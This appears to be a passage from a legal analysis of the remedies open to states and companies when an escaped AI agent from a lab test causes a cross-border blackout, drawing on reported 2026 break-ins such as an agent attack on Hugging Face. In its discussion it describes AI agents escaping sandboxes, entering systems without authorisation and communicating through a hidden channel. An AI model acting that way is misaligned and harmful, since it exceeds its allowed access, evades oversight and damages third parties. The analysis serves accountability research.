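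Security is a better reason for caution. A transcript of a successful break-in is close to instructions for another, and it may contain passwords and personal data from several victims. That justifies keeping transcripts from the public, but it is a poor reason to keep a victim from seeing the part about its own systems, because the victim needs to know which passwords to change and which flaw to fix. The lab can remove other victims' data before sharing that part.

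Legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients, may be the hardest obstacle. OpenAI describes CrowdStrike and other specialists as "third-party experts retained to assist counsel". Companies often arrange investigations this way after a breach, partly because American law may then protect the experts' analysis from disclosure. But the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981) that privilege covers communications and not the underlying facts, so a lab can't make a server log secret by giving it to a lawyer. In 2020 a federal court also ordered Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a hack, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit.

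So B should eventually be able to get the logs and transcripts from an American lab, but perhaps not the experts' explanation of them. Without that explanation, if the records were on the scale of those from the Hugging Face attack, B would have to repeat months of analysis with fewer people and without the engineers who built the system.

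## What the affected state may do on its own

State B might wait months for evidence from the lab, but the agent could reach another power distributor within minutes. International law gives B four ways to act without a court's permission: retorsion, countermeasures, necessity and self-defence.

| Response | What it lets B do | What B must show | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | Unfriendly acts that break no obligation | Nothing | B's own treaties |
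| Countermeasures | Suspend an obligation that it owes to A | A committed an internationally wrongful act | No force; proportionate; reversible where possible |
| Necessity | Breach an obligation that it owes to any state | Grave and imminent peril to an essential interest | Must be the only way; no serious harm to another state's essential interest |
| Self-defence | Use force | An armed attack | Necessary and proportionate force; a report to the Security Council |

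The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility cover countermeasures (Articles 22 and 49 to 54) and necessity (Article 25). Article 51 of the UN Charter covers self-defence.

### Retorsion and countermeasures

Retorsion includes cutting back diplomatic contacts, imposing embargoes and ending voluntary aid. In *The Plea of Necessity*, Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021) expect states to answer most hostile cyber operations this way. After Russia interfered in the 2016 American election, for example, the Obama administration expelled diplomats and imposed economic sanctions. B can take such steps after an accident without proving that A did anything wrong.

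But A can also use retorsion. The American export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 covered all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude that one government can abruptly change who has access to the most capable models. If B's companies and CERT depend on models from A, B has a good reason to limit the dispute.

A *countermeasure* is an act that would normally be illegal, such as withholding a payment that B owes A under a treaty, or breaking into a server in A. B may use one only to make A stop a wrongful act or repair the harm, never to punish it. B must first call on A to meet its obligations. It must also announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, unless it must act urgently to preserve its rights. The countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury and end once A complies. It may not violate fundamental human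 rights or the protection of A's diplomats.

Proportionality limits how the affected state may respond. In 1989 Hungary suspended and then abandoned work on a dam project it had agreed by treaty to build with Czechoslovakia, and in 1992 Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the Danube. In 1997 the ICJ found that Hungary had broken the treaty but that the diversion was disproportionate and therefore unlawful.

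Countermeasures are poorly suited to an AI accident because they are a response to a wrongful act, and in the basic case A has not committed one. An honest mistake about this would not excuse B. The International Law Commission warns that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril" if its view of the facts or law turns out to be wrong. A government that retaliated on a mistaken suspicion of misuse, like the one Hugging Face first had, would itself be committing a wrongful act.

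B's best chance of justifying countermeasures is to show that A breached its duty of due diligence, for example by ignoring a warning while the agent was active. Even then, A may deny that the duty binds states in cyberspace, and B takes the risk that a tribunal will agree with A. By the time B has settled on a response, the power will probably be back, so B could use countermeasures only to press for reparation and perhaps for assurances about future tests.

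### Why necessity suits an accident better

Under the plea of necessity, B may breach an obligation to a state that has done nothing wrong. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* points out that the plea depends on neither attribution nor earlier unlawful conduct. B therefore does not need to know whose agent is involved or whether anyone ordered the attack.

The closest precedent is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, in March 1967. After other methods failed to contain the oil, the British government bombed the ship to burn what was left. The government offered no legal justification but stressed the extreme danger, and no state protested. Like the outage in B, the spill was accidental and came from a private business abroad. The analogy is weaker on location, because the wreck was in no other country's territory,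 whereas the relay is inside State C.

Article 25 sets several conditions, which apply to the outage as follows:

- *An essential interest.* The Dutch government names the electricity grid as an example. B's own designation of the distributor as critical infrastructure helps, but does not settle the question.
- *A grave and imminent peril.* B must show more than a possible danger, though the plea also covers harm already under way. The experts behind the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* would require a threat that destroys the interest or leaves it largely unable to function. Germany lowers the bar for gravity as the interest becomes more important. Nine hours without power for 300,000 households might qualify, but a government could reasonably disagree.
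- *The only way.* If B has any lawful alternative, even a costly or inconvenient one, the plea fails.
- *No serious harm to another state's essential interest.* This protects C, A and any other state to which B owes the obligation. It applies even if B's own loss would be far greater.
- *No substantial contribution by B.* A may argue that the distributor left its control equipment exposed to the internet.

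The Tallinn experts thought that failing to protect a system would not prevent a state from pleading necessity. Lahmann (2023), in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, disagrees, because states now expect one another to maintain basic cybersecurity. He thinks B's failure to protect its system should count against its plea, preferably only if B was at fault, so that the rule does not penalise countries that could not afford better protection. This seems fair, although B might still have to answer for a private distributor's carelessness if B's regulators knew about it and did nothing.

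According to Lahmann, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland accept that necessity can apply to cyber emergencies. Under one of the national positions in CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, a state could use the plea before it has assessed the total damage, and for non-physical damage. That would help B in the first hours, when nobody knows how far the agent has spread.

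### The case against the plea

Governments rarely win by pleading necessity. In the Danube case, the ICJ accepted necessity as part of customary law but rejected Hungary's claim that suspending the dam project was the only way to avoid ecological damage. In 2004 it was also not convinced that the route Israel chose for its wall in the occupied Palestinian territory was the only means of protecting Israelis. Arbitrators hearing investors' claims against Argentina after its economic crisis reasoned that a government always has several ways to handle such a crisis.

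Federica Paddeu and Michael Waibel, two international lawyers whom Lahmann discusses, think judges apply the "only way" test with too much hindsight, since years later almost anyone can find something else the government might have tried. Lahmann considers hindsight a problem in cyber cases too, because officials have to decide quickly. But he does not think the test needs loosening, because a cyber incident usually has one identifiable source and a short list of possible responses. That is less true of an AI agent working from many short-lived machines.

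A more basic objection is that the plea invites abuse. In 1998, while the Commission was still drafting its articles, Britain warned that necessity "would be open to very serious abuse". Other critics argued that it favours powerful states. It would probably do so in cyberspace too, where few countries have the skills to disable a server abroad. There might also be no neutral judge at the time, so B would in practice decide for itself whether the danger was grave enough.

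Lahmann proposes that B write a staged emergency plan in advance. B would disconnect equipment, fix flaws and restore backups before doing anything to a foreign machine, and would normally contact the state where the activity came from. If B followed its plan openly, a court should give it the benefit of the doubt, even if a gentler measure would have worked. C's lawyers could check a decision against the plan, but the plan would not protect C from a bad decision.

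### From a blocked address to the lab's servers

B can block the relay's address on its own networks, disconnect the control system and refuse all traffic from the lab. These steps break no obligation to A or C, so B needs no special justification. Blocking all traffic from A would be much more drastic, but the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union allows a member to suspend international services if it immediately notifies the others. The main risk is practical, since customers of a cloud company often share addresses and a broad block might cut off a hospital in B from its own records.

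B may lawfully take control of the relay if C consents, but under Article 20 B must stay within the limits of that consent. If C lets B copy the server's disk, B may not use the server to break into the lab. The consent must also come from the state. A hosting company can hand over its own records, but it cannot waive C's sovereignty, and an engineer at C's CERT may have no authority to do so either. It is usually simpler for the hosting company to disconnect the server.

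Without C's consent, B would have to rely on necessity, unless C had ignored a warning, in which case B could take countermeasures. (A government that shares Britain's view of sovereignty might say that entering the server needs no justification.) Norway has described a similar situation, in which someone uses infrastructure in a third country for an internationally wrongful cyber operation. It thinks the victim may sometimes disrupt the operation, even though this violates the third country's sovereignty. An accident at a private lab is not an internationally wrongful operation, so Norway's example does not quite cover it, but Article 25 itself does not require a wrongful operation.

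On the invented facts, B's plea would probably fail, because the distributor can switch to manual operation and block the address, and C's CERT may answer within hours. The plea would be stronger if the relay were attacking several distributors in midwinter, hospitals were running out of backup power, the distributors could not isolate their equipment in time, and nobody in C was answering. In that case, B could try to take the relay offline for a few hours.

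B would still need a reasonable expectation that this would work. If the agent has other machines ready, losing one may barely slow it down. B should also leave the disk intact as evidence. If the server also runs a service that C depends on, such as ambulance dispatch, the plea fails however serious the outage in B is. Even if the plea succeeds, Article 27 leaves open whether B must compensate the hosting company.

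Disabling the lab's servers in A is much harder to justify. A phone call to A or the lab is lawful, and it is more likely to work because the lab can stop its agent everywhere. If A refused to act on B's warning, B could argue for a countermeasure, provided the duty A had broken was binding. The measure would have to be temporary. Arimatsu and Schmitt note that permanently interfering with how a system works can count as a use of force, which the rules on countermeasures forbid.

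B's action could also harm other countries, because the lab may serve customers worldwide from the same data centre and some of its computers may be in a third state. A countermeasure against A is lawful only in relation to A. If a foreign customer only loses some business, that customer's government has no grounds for complaint, but if B breaches an obligation to that government, B needs a separate justification. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* gives the example of shutting down equipment that a whole region uses to communicate.

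A small country may also need help to do any of this. Estonia thinks that one state may take countermeasures on behalf of another, while France thinks it may not. Legal theory has not settled whether a plea of necessity *justifies* B's act or only *excuses* B. If it justifies the act, an ally can probably join in, but if it only excuses B, the ally may be committing a wrong of its own. B would do better to ask allies for help on B's own networks, which raises none of these problems.

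### Sanctions on the lab

B could bar the lab from public contracts, refuse visas to its managers or restrict its business in B. These measures are retorsion unless they breach a trade or investment treaty with A. Freezing the lab's money is more likely to breach one, and if it did, B would need another justification. B also cannot count on the rules for countermeasures if a treaty has its own system of enforcement. World Trade Organization law, for instance, requires members to get permission before suspending trade concessions over a breach of its rules.

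If B belongs to the European Union, it can ask for a joint response. Under its "cyber diplomacy toolbox", adopted in 2017, the EU can respond to malicious cyber activity with diplomatic measures ranging from talks and public statements to sanctions. It first used the sanctions in July 2020, when it imposed travel bans and asset freezes on six people and three organisations over attacks that included WannaCry and NotPetya, two destructive malware attacks of 2017.

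The EU's 2019 sanctions regime covers unauthorised access to computers and interference with them, if the effect is significant and the threat comes from outside the EU. The outage in B seems to meet these conditions, since electricity is one of the services the rules mention. EU governments can also add to the sanctions list those who facilitate an attack by failing to act. But the preamble to the 2019 decision says that sanctions should focus on wilful attacks, because sanctions are meant to deter. Although the preamble is only a guide to interpretation, a lab that had lost control of an agent would have a strong case for annulling its listing.

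A criminal customer who directed the agent would be an ordinary target for sanctions. A lab that kept the agent running after a warning is a less clear case, and EU governments, which must agree unanimously, might well disagree about it. Sanctioning a major lab would also hurt Europe. An asset freeze forbids people in the EU to provide funds to the company, so hospitals and businesses would have to stop paying for its models. After an accident, the AI Office's power to demand corrective measures is a better tool, where it applies. The milder measures in the toolbox remain useful, because EU governments can jointly ask A for an explanation without accusing anyone of an attack.

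### Force against an "unwilling or unable" state

Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state may defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". On the usual view, only the gravest uses of force qualify, and a nine-hour blackout probably falls well short. The United States holds that any unlawful use of force is enough, and France accepts that an operation causing no physical damage or injury could qualify. Even so, Arimatsu and Schmitt found in 2021 that no state had yet relied on self-defence against a cyber operation.

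Some governments also claim that when a private group launches an armed attack from another country, the victim state may use force there without that country's consent if its government is *unwilling or unable* to stop the group. Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* traces the idea to the law of neutrality and to the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when Britain used force on American territory against Canadian rebels and their supporters. The United States relied on the claim far more often after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

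The claim remains controversial. Terranova cites a survey that found that ten states, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Turkey, had endorsed it explicitly and three had done so implicitly. Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador and Cuba rejected it when a coalition bombed the Islamic State group in Syria. Russia used similar language in 2002 about Chechen fighters in Georgia, but in 2014 it said that military action without Syria's consent or the Security Council's approval was unlawful. The ICJ has been reluctant to accept self-defence against private attackers who have no clear connection to a state.

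Most AI incidents would fail these tests, so no one would need to decide whether the claim is good law. None of the known break-ins of 2026 came close to an armed attack. A can normally stop its own lab and has strong reason to do so once it knows of the incident. If A ignores B's warning, it may look unwilling, but that does not make a blackout an armed attack.

The claim is more dangerous for C. Terranova worries that the least developed countries will often be unable to stop private groups that attack others with AI, and that powerful states will use this as an excuse to enter their territory. She would drop the word "unable" from the test, so that a victim could use force only if the host government refused to act. This would protect a country like C, whose only failing is a shortage of specialists. But the victim of a devastating attack, perhaps by someone running a downloaded model,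 might then have no right to use force against the source. Necessity may not provide that right either, because the Tallinn experts could not agree on whether it ever permits force.

### Automated defence and misreading

Software may make several of these choices. Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, explain that a power grid may have to isolate a hacked substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading. No official can approve that in time. They consider fully autonomous defence largely conceptual so far, but automated blocking is already common.

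They propose that operators decide in advance what the software may do alone. In a power grid it might isolate part of a network or filter traffic for a limited time, but it could not touch the relays that protect equipment from dangerous currents. The software would have to call a person, or fall back to a safer mode, if any of four values crossed a set limit:

- how long the action has lasted;
- how confident the software is in its assessment;
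- how risky the action is;
- how much it affects systems outside the operator's control.

Yazdinejad and colleagues would also require tamper-resistant logs and prompt notice to neighbouring operators. The limit on outside effects may be the hardest to set, because software in B cannot easily detect what else a blocked server in C is doing.

*Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026) argues that governments should authorise narrow, reversible steps in advance, such as cancelling passwords or suspending an agent on a company's own systems, but should themselves approve any entry into a third country's systems. Similarly, a White House memorandum of August 2026 lets vetted American companies carry out specified surveillance of foreign criminal organisations if the government approves each operation in writing.

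Baldoni's distinction is close to the one already in international law. B generally needs no justification for what its software does on B's own networks. Once the software enters a server in C, B may have to show that this was the only way to respond to a grave peril. A program reacting in milliseconds cannot find out whether C would have helped.

Automation also makes it easier to mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose the agent disables the distributor during a political dispute between A and B. B's software blocks a large range of addresses in A and isolates a substation near the border, which disturbs the grid in A. Engineers in A see unexplained trouble coming from B and may suspect retaliation. Yazdinejad and colleagues warn that a neighbour could see such a defensive step as hostile. Each government now has some evidence that the other attacked it, although neither has yet made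 a decision.

Human approval helps only if the person approving has better information than the software. The human investigators at Hugging Face also misjudged the attack. Baldoni wants investigators to establish whether someone ordered the harm or the agent acted unexpectedly, malfunctioned, or fell under someone else's control. B cannot determine this from its own logs. Before approving any step outside B's networks, an official should therefore ask whether anyone has contacted the other country's government and, if possible, the lab there.

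## Compensation and other remedies

Restoring the power does not recover the 40 million euros. Courts treat a broken machine very differently from a lost day's trade, so suppose the loss divides like this:

- The distributor spends 6 million euros replacing damaged control equipment, and loses another 4 million through overtime, investigators' fees and unsold electricity.
- Factories, shops and other businesses lose 25 million euros in production and sales.
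- Households lose 5 million euros, mostly in spoiled food and damaged appliances, or about 17 euros each.

| Route | Who claims | Against whom | Where | Where it usually stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim between states | State B | State A | An international court or tribunal, if A agrees | No wrongful act, or no court |
| Civil suit in B | Distributor, businesses, households | The lab | B's courts | Collecting the money |
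| Civil suit in A | The same | The lab | A's courts | Proof of carelessness, and lost trade |
| Suit against a government | The same | State A | B's or A's courts | Immunity |
| EU product liability | Households | The lab | B's courts, if B is in the EU | The lab never sold the model |
| Insurance | Policyholders | Their own insurers | The claims office, then a court | Exclusions and waiting periods |

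### Claims between governments

If A committed an internationally wrongful act, Articles 30 to 37 of the International Law Commission's articles set out what it owes. A must stop the act if it is continuing and, where circumstances require, offer assurances that it won't happen again. A promise to inspect labs' sandboxes would be one such assurance, and B might value it more than money. A must also make full reparation, which takes three forms:

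- *Restitution* restores the earlier situation. Here it could mean deleting the passwords and files that the agent copied.
- *Compensation* covers financial loss, including lost profits that B can establish.
- *Satisfaction* covers injuries that money doesn't repair, usually through an apology or an acknowledgement of the breach.

In theory, B could recover the most through this route, which could cover all 40 million euros. B can claim for its companies and households as well as for itself. A government normally has to wait until its citizens have tried the other state's courts, but the Commission's 2006 articles on diplomatic protection drop that condition for people who had no relevant connection with the other state, such as someone who was at home in B when the power failed.

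In the basic case, though, A has committed no wrongful act and owes nothing. In Variant 1, where A ignores a warning, B can claim that A breached its duty of due diligence, but B must then show what harm the breach caused. In the Bosnian genocide case, the ICJ awarded no money for Serbia's failure to prevent the massacre because it could not conclude that Serbia would have averted it by acting. Suppose B's warning reached A in the third hour of the outage, after the agent had disabled the control system. A phone call to the lab might not have restored power any sooner, so B would recover little compensation unless the agent damaged something else after the warning.

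B also needs a court with jurisdiction, and the ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented, through a treaty, a special agreement or a general declaration accepting its jurisdiction. Fewer than half of the UN's members have made such a declaration. The United States, the home state of all four labs behind the 2026 break-ins, withdrew its declaration in the 1980s, during the Nicaragua case. Disputes under the Budapest Convention also go to the ICJ or to arbitration only if the states concerned agree.

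Even a state that wins a judgment may wait a long time to be paid. In 1949, the ICJ ordered Albania to pay Britain about 844,000 pounds for the *Corfu Channel* explosions. Albania refused to pay, and the two countries settled for two million dollars in 1992.

### Suing the lab in State B

The distributor does not need its government's help to sue the lab, and it does not need to show that any state did wrong.

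Courts in B would probably accept the case. In 1976 the European Court of Justice ruled on a Dutch nursery's complaint that salt dumped into the Rhine by a French mining company had damaged its plants. The court held that the nursery could sue either where the damage happened or where its cause arose. That rule applies to defendants based in the EU. For an American lab, each member state applies its own rules, many of which also allow a suit where the damage occurred.

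B's law would probably govern the claim too. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, the law of the country where the direct damage occurs generally governs civil wrongs, wherever the cause was. The court can still take A's safety rules into account when it judges the lab's behaviour, so a lab that had followed those rules could cite its compliance in its defence.

The distributor must then prove that the lab was careless and that its carelessness caused the outage. A court would ask what a reasonable lab would have done, and after 2026 a lab can hardly argue that nobody knew agents could escape. OpenAI's own report, which lists warning signs from May onwards, would be damaging evidence in a case about its tests. The lab in the invented case had no such warning, which weakens the distributor's claim. The lab could argue that it took reasonable care, and that a blackout was a different kind of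 harm from the widely reported data breaches. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that the remaining gaps in liability for AI agents are widest for the companies that develop the models.

Compensation depends on the kind of loss as well as on fault. In *Spartan Steel*, an English case from 1972, a contractor's workers carelessly cut a cable, and a steel factory lost power for more than 14 hours. The factory recovered £368 for the metal spoiled in its furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal, but nothing for the £1,767 it would have earned on four more batches. German courts make a similar distinction between property damage and purely financial loss, and once awarded damages for eggs that died in an incubator during a power cut. French law more readily compensates purely financial losses if they are direct and certain.

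Under English or German law, the distributor might recover its 10 million euros, provided the court treats the disabled equipment as damaged property. Households might recover their 5 million. The businesses would have to bear most of their 25 million in losses themselves, even if everyone agreed that the lab had been reckless.

AI companies often limit their liability by contract to roughly what a customer paid over the previous year, but a distributor that never bought anything from the lab never agreed to that limit. If the distributor did have a subscription, the lab might argue that the limit covers the outage, and the distributor would answer that its subscription had nothing to do with the test. In variant 3, the distributor can also sue the criminal customer, who is plainly at fault but probably can't pay.

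### Collecting the money

If A and B are both in the EU, courts in A will readily enforce a judgment from B's courts. Otherwise, enforcement is the stage at which the suit is most likely to fail.

The obvious treaty is the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, which the EU and the United Kingdom have joined and the United States has signed but not ratified. Ratification would not help the distributor much. For civil wrongs, the convention mainly covers judgments about death, injury or damage to tangible property, and only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country that gave the judgment. Because the lab acted in A, it could argue that it did nothing in B, where the court is.

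Without a treaty, American courts apply state law, which in most states favours enforcing foreign money judgments. But they first check that the foreign court had jurisdiction over the defendant, and they tend to ask whether the defendant had directed any activity at that country. Nobody at the lab directed anything at B. The agent got there through a rented server in C while looking for something else. The lab could therefore have an easier time resisting payment because the agent reached B by accident.

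The distributor's position would improve if the lab argued the merits in B's court without contesting jurisdiction, because that usually counts as accepting the court's authority. The lab's lawyers will be careful to avoid this. It would also help if the lab had customers or bank accounts in B, because the distributor could then collect there without going through A's courts.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives a smaller example of these difficulties. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He did not proceed, and the questions of jurisdiction and applicable law went unanswered.

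### Suing where the lab is

The distributor can avoid the enforcement problem by suing in A. B's government may be able to sue there too, as an ordinary claimant, for damage to its own property.

Suppose the lab is in California. A state law known as AB 316, in force since January, prevents a company from using the defence people worry about most, that its AI caused the harm on its own. To hold the lab liable, the distributor still has to prove carelessness and causation.

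California, like England, generally does not allow claims for lost trade without injury or property damage. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. The state's supreme court rejected their claims in 2019 because they had suffered no injury or property damage. A claim for the 25 million euros would face the same objection unless the court applied B's law and that law allowed such claims.

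The lab might also ask the court to send the case back to B as the more convenient place for a trial. Union Carbide succeeded with this argument after the 1984 Bhopal gas disaster, when an American judge sent the Indian victims' claims to India on condition that the company accept the authority of the Indian courts. A similar condition would help the distributor, because it would remove the lab's best objection to paying a judgment from B.

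### Two suits over the Hugging Face attack

Two pending cases in San Francisco test some of this, though neither would compensate a victim.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI on September 29. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computers without authorisation, and seeks no damages. According to the complaint, about 700 agents took part in the attack, out of some 1,200 that had been communicating through a hidden channel. LASST was not hacked, but says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. A court may or may not accept that argument.

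*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The lawsuit relies partly on California's computer crime statute, so LASST faces the same problem of proving intent that a prosecutor would. An ordinary negligence claim would avoid that problem, but it would need a claimant that had suffered a loss itself. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

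California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed the second suit on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) explains that he argues OpenAI's practices are a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers the community at large. He wants the court to change those practices and take away any profits that came from them. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab has found. This is largely true of the break-ins, but it is a weak defence.

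A public nuisance suit by California's attorney general might make B's households safer, but it would not compensate them, because the attorney general sues on behalf of the people of California. The theory is still of interest to B because it concerns danger to a whole community.

### Why State A is usually immune

The distributor might prefer to sue A itself, particularly if a government agency ran the test. Under customary international law, one state's courts generally can't hear a suit against another state over its official acts, though they can over commercial ones, such as failing to pay a supplier. Regulating a lab badly is an official act, and testing a model for national security almost certainly is too.

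Many countries make an exception to immunity for injury and property damage on their own territory, but it may not apply here because the officials were in A. The 2004 UN convention on state immunity, which has not entered into force, limits the exception to cases where the person who did the harm was in the country at the time.

Courts have applied national versions of this rule to computer intrusions. An American citizen in Maryland claimed that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, but a US appeals court dismissed his case in 2017 because part of the wrong had taken place abroad. In 2022 the English High Court allowed a similar claim to proceed against Saudi Arabia, brought by a dissident whose phones had been infected in London. A distributor in a country that follows the English approach would have a chance against A, but it would still have to find property of A's that was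 not immune from seizure.

Victims may also be unable to sue in A's own courts. The United States lets people sue it for its employees' carelessness, but not over injuries suffered in a foreign country. In 2004 the Supreme Court confirmed that this exception applies even if the careless decision was made in America.

### The new EU rules on defective products

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A person seeking compensation must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes either point excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it when the claimant shows that it is likely.

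The power company cannot recover anything under the directive. Only human beings can claim, and the directive does not cover property used exclusively for professional purposes, such as a distributor's control system, or purely financial losses, such as unsold electricity. The factories and shops are excluded for much the same reasons.

Households seem to have a stronger claim. Spoiled food is damaged private property, and the new directive drops the old rule that excluded property damage below 500 euros. A household is unlikely to sue over 17 euros, but a consumer organisation can sue on behalf of many people at once.

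They would probably still lose, because a manufacturer escapes liability if it shows that it never put the product on the market or into service in the EU. A lab testing an unreleased model in A has done neither. If the agent ran on a model already on sale in Europe, the outcome would depend on whether the tested version counts as the one on sale. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which could exclude some of the downloadable models in variant 4.

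A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault easier to prove in ordinary civil claims over AI, but the EU never adopted it.

### What insurance would cover

The distributor's own insurer is probably its fastest source of compensation. A typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access to the policyholder's systems, whether or not anyone intended it. Ordinary property policies increasingly exclude losses from computer incidents, so a distributor without separate cyber cover may not be insured for them.

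The best-known exclusion concerns war and state attacks. After the NotPetya malware of 2017, which several governments blamed on Russia, insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck, which claimed losses of about $1.4 billion. An American appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023, holding that the old war exclusion did not apply to such an attack, and the parties settled. By then, the Lloyd's market in London had told its insurers to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

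An accident at a private lab should fall outside that exclusion, since no state was behind it. In the first weeks, however, the insurer may suspect a foreign intelligence service, as Hugging Face suspected misuse, and withhold payment until it knows more. If A's defence ministry ordered the test, the distributor might have a stronger claim against A but a weaker one against its insurer.

Insurance would also pay the businesses little. Cover for lost trade commonly starts only after a waiting period, often eight to twelve hours, so a shop might be able to claim for one hour of a nine-hour outage, or for nothing. Many cyber policies also exclude failures of the public power supply.

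An insurer that pays the distributor normally takes over its claim against the lab, has better lawyers and can pursue the claim for longer. The lab may have liability insurance of its own, though since January American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general business policies. Tran reports that some insurers are instead trying policies written specifically for AI errors, such as false statements by chatbots.

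### What Hugging Face and Australia asked for

Hugging Face did not sue OpenAI, even though it was clearly the victim and OpenAI had admitted causing the harm and documented the cause. According to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* (2026), Hugging Face's head, Clement Delangue, instead asked for the agents' full traces and for computing power worth 100 million dollars so that the Hugging Face community could build defences. By July 27, OpenAI had not agreed to either request.

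He has kept the legal question open. In an August 2 interview (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026), he said cyberattacks "need to stay illegal" even when an agent carries them out, and called for mandatory disclosure. OpenAI has since let outside reviewers read some of the traces, but neither company appears to have announced a payment or settlement.

The 100 million dollars was a request for a contribution to other people's safety. It did not measure Hugging Face's loss, so a court would not have awarded it as damages. The Next Web argues that the amount makes sense only if the attack was a new kind of event, as Delangue claims, and that if engineers simply misconfigured a sandbox, OpenAI owes an apology rather than a fund. A court would be more likely to award damages for a misconfigured sandbox, because that is ordinary carelessness, which judges know how to deal with, while a truly unforeseeable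 escape might leave nobody liable. In the CBS interview, Delangue himself compared the agents to a dishwasher and said that engineers had made mistakes.

Australia received more, also without going to court. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports a commitment of money to improve cyber defences, in addition to the apology and the task force. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes the safeguards the company was changing.

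OpenAI is a company, but its apology and promise to do better are close to what a state would have to give as satisfaction and assurances of non-repetition. Its wish to keep doing business in Australia probably counted for more than any legal claim. A small country that matters less to the lab's sales might get a weaker response. The money was also for future defences, whereas the distributor in B, with a specific bill for 10 million euros, would be seeking compensation for damage already done, which the labs have not yet publicly agreed to pay.

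### Paying without a wrongful act

Some parts of international law require compensation for cross-border harm even if nobody broke a rule. This obligation is usually called *liability*, and it suits accidents much better than *responsibility*, which applies to wrongful acts.

The Trail smelter case is the oldest example. Canada paid the United States 350,000 dollars for damage up to 1932, and in 1938 the tribunal awarded another 78,000 dollars for later damage to land and timber. It refused to compensate local businesses whose customers had become poorer, because that loss was too indirect and uncertain. Canada had agreed in advance to pay for past damage, so the case is much more useful as an example of compensation by a willing state than as evidence of what an unwilling state must do.

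The 1972 Space Liability Convention is the strictest of these regimes. A state is absolutely liable for damage on the ground caused by an object it launches into space, even if a private company owned the object and everyone took every precaution. After the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 crashed in Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars for the search and clean-up, less than half of what it had spent. The Soviet Union paid three million in 1981 without admitting liability. If A had accepted a similar treaty for AI agents, B could skip the arguments over attribution, due diligence and sovereignty and go straight to negotiating the amount.

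Two nuclear treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, make the company operating a reactor solely liable for an accident, even if it was not at fault. The company must carry insurance. In return, its liability may be capped, and victims generally have to sue in the country where the accident happened. Under the Paris Convention, the cap must now be at least 700 million euros, many times the loss in B. But the treaties bind only their members. The Soviet Union had joined neither before Chernobyl and paid foreign victims nothing, so governments such as West Germany's compensated their own farmers.

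In 2006 the International Law Commission set out general principles for hazardous activities. Under these principles, states should ensure "prompt and adequate compensation" for victims abroad, operators should carry insurance and be liable without proof of fault, and funds should cover any shortfall. The principles are not binding and, like the Commission's 2001 articles on prevention, cover only harm with physical causes.

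Governments sometimes pay compensation even when no treaty requires it. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test was more than twice as powerful as expected, and fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The United States paid Japan two million dollars the following year, expressly without accepting legal liability. A government whose own agency had let an AI agent escape could likewise pay the harmed country without accepting liability, which might cost less than a legal dispute.

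### Would this work for AI agents?

Walton's 2017 Yale Law Journal article, *Duties Owed*, makes the fullest case for extending this kind of liability to computer networks. Her main example is the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which destroyed thousands of computers and which the United States blamed on North Korea. Attacks of that size fall below the thresholds for the use of force and prohibited intervention, so it is hard to identify the rule they break. Walton objects to other scholars' proposals to stretch the rules, because a broader ban on intervention could catch human rights groups working abroad and a looser right to retaliate could lead to escalation.

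On her account, the customary duty to prevent and redress transboundary harm requires harm above a certain severity and a sufficiently close causal link between the activity and the damage. The link does not have to be physical, so a blackout caused by software would count. She also expects states to accept this duty more readily than a finding that they broke the law.

Walton's argument is more attractive for accidents than for the state-sponsored attacks she had in mind. North Korea was unlikely to compensate Sony, whereas A has no quarrel with B and could pay without embarrassment. But she would hold a state liable for an attack it sponsored, while A merely had the lab on its territory, and its taxpayers would ask why they should pay for a private company's test. It is also doubtful that customary international law already goes this far. After decades of work on the subject, the Commission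 produced only non-binding principles, which place liability first on the operator. Walton's idea is a good proposal for a treaty, but B would probably fail if it brought a claim on this basis now.

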